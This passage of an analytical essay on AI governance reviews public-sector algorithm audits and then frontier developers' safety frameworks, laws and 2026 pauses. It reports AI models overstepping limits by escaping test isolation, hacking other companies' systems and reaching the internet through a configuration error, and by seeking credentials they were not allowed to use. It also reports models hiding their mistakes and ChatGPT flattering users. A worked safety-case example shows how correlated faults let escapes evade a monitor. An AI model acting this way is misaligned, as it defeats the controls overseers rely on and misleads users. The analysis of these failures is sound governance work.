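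Nobody will assess a system that isn't in the inventory, and an agency that is unsure whether its tool counts as AI can leave it out, much as an employer can decide that Local Law 144 does not apply. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to assess the city's tools and handle complaints. Late that summer, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced little else.

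In 2025, the Comptroller found that New York State had no effective framework for governing AI in its agencies, so the state government was not ahead of the city.

These audits offer less evidence on training than on inventories. The clearest finding is in the Comptroller's review of Local Law 144, which recommended training staff across the enforcing department to handle complaints about hiring tools. That would help complaints reach the right staff, but it would not teach anyone to recognise a poor bias audit. Canada's directive requires training for employees who review and oversee automated decisions. Bitar and colleagues warn that such employees may still trust a system's output too much, so a record that they attended training would be weak evidence that they can catch the system's mistakes.

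### Which steps the records reach

| Record | Noticing | Recording | Changing the system | Answering to someone outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian impact assessments | Prompted by set questions | Required, and published | Little public evidence | Penalties available, but no disciplinary action by the third review |
| New York City bias audits | Differences by race and sex only | Required, but employers decide whether they are covered | One employer avoided the tools in the city | Fines available, but weak enforcement in the first two years |
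| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Bias found in tests and again in the pilot | Assessments, test results and pilot data | Model revised, then abandoned | Journalists examined it after the city had stopped |

Amsterdam is the only one of the three where outsiders can follow a particular hazard from a test result to a changed system, because the city disclosed several versions of the model and not just a final document. Canada could make something similar possible with little extra work. Its departments already complete the questionnaire twice, once when design begins and once before the system goes into use, but they have to publish only the final results. If they published both, anyone could compare them to see which risks a department had found and what it had done about them in between.

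## How safety frameworks have worked at the leading AI companies

Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a pilot went badly. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have promised to follow rules they wrote in advance when making such decisions. Their safety frameworks set out which dangers call for stronger protection or a pause. Events in 2026 tested several of these rules.

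Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own policies and announcements. It is most informative about the third step, changing or delaying a system because of a hazard. It is less informative about noticing hazards, because a company can't report a hazard it has missed until that hazard causes trouble. It is least informative about answering to outsiders, who have had little power over these decisions.

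### How a framework is built

A framework names a few dangers and sets a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much more serious. Staff test new models against the thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model or, for the gravest dangers, before developing it further. Senior managers then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

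Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it, and one concerns AI that automates research. The lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training. Anthropic's safeguards at that level include filters on requests and answers, limits on which customers can bypass the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

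Anthropic's research threshold is defined unusually precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress "dramatically" accelerates, probably because AI is doing the research. Dramatic acceleration means making two years' normal progress in one. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, they make a ninefold annual gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so making that gain in one year would meet the definition. But someone at Anthropic still has to estimate what the normal rate would have been without AI's help.

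OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

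These thresholds are based on what a model can do, whereas most of the older methods estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. This suits dangers with no accident record to estimate from. It also lets a company prepare safeguards before a model needs them. However, it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies did not resolve the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

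Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in these ambiguous cases. The thresholds did not require this, and a less cautious company could have concluded from the same tests that its model was still below them.

### What a safety case adds

A threshold marks the point at which a company should take more care, but doesn't define how much care is enough. To judge that, some industries use a safety case, which is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes preparing structured safety documents before any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear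 plants.

In an invented example of such a case, a company argues that a model will not reach the internet undetected during training. It claims that the model's isolated environment fails in only 1 of every 1,000 runs and that a monitor catches 95% of the escapes. It supports the first claim with the results of attacks by its security team, and the second with a test in which staff staged 100 escapes and the monitor caught 95.

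If the two protections fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000 runs. The company plans 10,000 runs, so the expected number of undetected escapes is 0.5. Suppose instead that half of the faults that let the model out also disconnect the monitor. The monitor then misses all of those escapes and 5% of the rest, or 52.5% overall. The expected number of undetected escapes rises to about five, even though both original test results are still correct.

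The main benefit of writing down the safety case is that a critic can find and challenge the assumption of independence, which a table of test results might omit. But this works only if the critic can see the argument and has enough authority to delay the training. The safety case could become a formality if the training team writes and approves it alone.

The same method could in principle cover ordinary ethical hazards. For example, a company could be required to argue that its chatbot will not seriously mislead people about their own work, and to provide evidence from users as well as from tests. The September guidelines don't include this requirement because they are about training frontier models safely.

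### The outside rules

Legislators have made parts of these voluntary frameworks law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar in design. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their AI Act duties.

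| Rule | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
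| Safety chapter of the EU code | Adopt a safety framework; assess and reduce systemic risks; report on each model to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. Neither of the other two states requires them, and New York's law only makes developers describe how they use third parties to assess risk.

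The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the lowest amount the New York law covers, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The original New York bill allowed penalties ten times as high, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

More promisingly, the New York law lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives a voluntary promise legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains its own policy. The state would most easily be able to fine a company for breaking the legal document, which need not contain the company's most ambitious promises.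 But the New York law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so the other document could still have legal consequences.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, went further than these laws. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with separate lists of what it will do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

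Anthropic gave three main reasons. The ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

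Anthropic's broader argument is that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious because the danger to the public depends on the whole industry. But Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because of what it expected to happen, before keeping it would have meant falling behind.

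Anthropic foresaw much of the problem in 2023, when it recognised that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company and hoped that governments would be coordinating them by the time they were needed. It misjudged how governments would respond. Outside pressure, from competitors and the absence of regulation, weakened the commitment in its policy.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that some observers now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant disputed that the promise had always depended on other companies making the same one, arguing that the policy could have stated that condition if Anthropic had meant it.

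At least some of these commitments have been useful. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters against weapons misuse, and the company put its third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy. In its new policy, Anthropic keeps a narrower promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

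Announcing the change was also better than quietly ignoring the old rule. But the company that made the promise could withdraw it, and nobody outside had the power to object. King and Lenox found the same weakness in the chemical industry's programme, which had no effective sanctions. From January, New York will require a developer that materially changes its legally required framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but will not require anyone to accept that justification.

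In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders will learn more about what the company does but will have less to hold it to.

### OpenAI's pauses and disclosures

OpenAI paused twice after its models repeatedly acted outside the limits it had set. The table covers the main events of the summer and early autumn.

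| Event in 2026 | Had OpenAI foreseen the hazard? | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| July: staff try out a model built for long tasks | Not fully, because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed | Paused access and wrote new tests |
| Disclosed in July: models taking a hacking test get past their isolation and break into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site | Yes in general, since it had tried to isolate them, but the controls failed | Paused some research, strengthened isolation and extended monitoring |
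| August: a coming model, Astra, may have reached the Critical level for hacking | Yes, because its framework had a threshold for this | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| September: a research model uses a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Yes by then, but it had missed this error | Paused training of its most capable models, then barred internet access during such training |
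| September: researchers raise security concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, before release | Delayed the release |

The framework was useful in August because a threshold written in advance gave OpenAI a reason to restrict a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions as burdensome. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. But the framework had not ensured that the basic protections were ready. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every training run or test in which models could use tools.

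Failure to foresee the hazard therefore explains only part of what went wrong. OpenAI had isolated its models because it knew they might reach other systems. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, blames both models that improved faster than expected and internal practices that the company could have improved. Many security experts gave a simpler explanation, that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. The configuration error in September supports their view. More brainstorming about possible harms would probably have helped with the long-task model, whose failures were new, but in the other cases OpenAI mainly needed to check that its existing protections worked.

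The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public learned of the restart only about three weeks later. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages. Models in research stay in isolated environments, models that staff use undergo alignment tests and close monitoring, and models released to the public have further protections against misuse.

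OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. But under the targets OpenAI published in August, the order itself could take up to an hour, and a model could do a lot of damage in that time. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work.

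### How much the public learned, and why

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, including some in which models concealed mistakes or looked for credentials they had no permission to use. The earliest dated from the previous October. OpenAI also introduced deadlines of six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer. Any employee can flag an incident and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against publishing it.

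These rules may lead to more disclosure than the law will. New York defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most kinds count only if someone was killed or injured, or if a catastrophic risk caused harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that many of the incidents OpenAI disclosed do not meet this definition. The state will also keep individual reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2028.

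It is hard to tell how much outside pressure influenced OpenAI. The company announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Members of Congress had been promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill since the summer (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*). In the Hugging Face case, the victim was another company, so the incident would have been hard to keep private.

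Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's summer announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported. Her criticism is fair because outsiders mostly have OpenAI's word for what it changed, but it is less fair to the pauses, since a company that wanted only good publicity could have found an easier way to get it than delaying its best models.

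### What outside reviewers can see and do

Outside reviewers could check such claims. Anthropic's policy sets detailed rules for them, some of which are strong. A reviewing organisation must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and its survival should not depend on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Each section of the risk report goes to at least one reviewer, with nothing removed except for legal reasons. Reviewers publish their comments, including any disagreement with Anthropic's reasoning or with what it left out of the public version.

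The rules are weaker on when a review happens. Anthropic must commission one only if a report covers a model above the research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The company decides whether both conditions hold. The first condition leaves out models that could be dangerous in other ways. The second is sensible because it lets Anthropic avoid a compulsory review by publishing more. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required a review, though it was running trials.

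The reviewers' influence is also limited because they see the report only after the company has acted on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and make the decisions that depend on it. They then send it to the board and the trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. For now, reviewers can embarrass the company over a decision but can't prevent it, unlike Stanford's panel, whose concerns held up the grant money.

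About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so, like ISO/IEC 42001 certification, it could give a favorable result for a well-run process that led to a poor decision.

Outside evaluators can create hazards. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set something up incorrectly. Giving outsiders more access is still worthwhile, but testers need the same security controls as the developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and to support independent assessment, which would at least make testers less dependent on the companies they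 test.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had a panel of experts grade seven developers for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The grades predate the events of 2026 and rest mainly on public documents and companies' answers to questions. The panel could identify a missing policy from these, but it had no way to discover that a research environment was misconfigured.

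### Where everyday ethical harms fit

Almost nothing in these frameworks concerns discrimination, deception of ordinary users or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns through its usage rules and research on social impacts. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main dangers in its first framework, in 2023, but removed it from the list in 2025. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the New York law with most other state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or deception of consumers.

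New York's definition of catastrophic risk can exclude such harms entirely. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot seriously worsened the mental health of 10,000 people, each in a separate series of private conversations, the total harm would be far greater than that of an accident that injured 51 people. It still would not meet the definition, because there was no single incident.

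The EU code is broader, since its safety chapter requires developers to always assess the risk of harmful manipulation and asks them to consider threats to public health and fundamental rights. But it describes manipulation as a strategic attempt to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. That description does not cover a chatbot that flatters a lonely user because users reward flattery, since the chatbot has no such strategy.

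A separate process for catastrophic risks makes sense because they need specialist tests and secrecy about some results, and because a framework that covered every possible harm might give the worst ones too little attention. But the strongest controls, such as the power to stop a release, may then not apply to the harms that users are most likely to encounter.

OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, so the only evidence against the update was a few people's impressions.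 It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

So people had at least vaguely noticed the hazard before release, and researchers had been publishing studies of chatbot flattery for years. The failure came at the third step. OpenAI then said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure. That change probably helped more than another list of possible harms would have, because it gave the testers' doubts some weight against the satisfaction scores.

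US states have since sued OpenAI over harm to vulnerable people who used ChatGPT. The complaints' claims about what the company knew and what caused particular injuries remain allegations unless a court finds them proved. Independently of the lawsuits, OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that excessive agreement could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. After that, the company could hardly argue that this general kind of harm was unforeseeable, though the acknowledgment does not establish that ChatGPT caused any specific death or illness, or that OpenAI's later precautions were inadequate. For later cases, the harder questions are what the company did about the hazard and whether that was enough.
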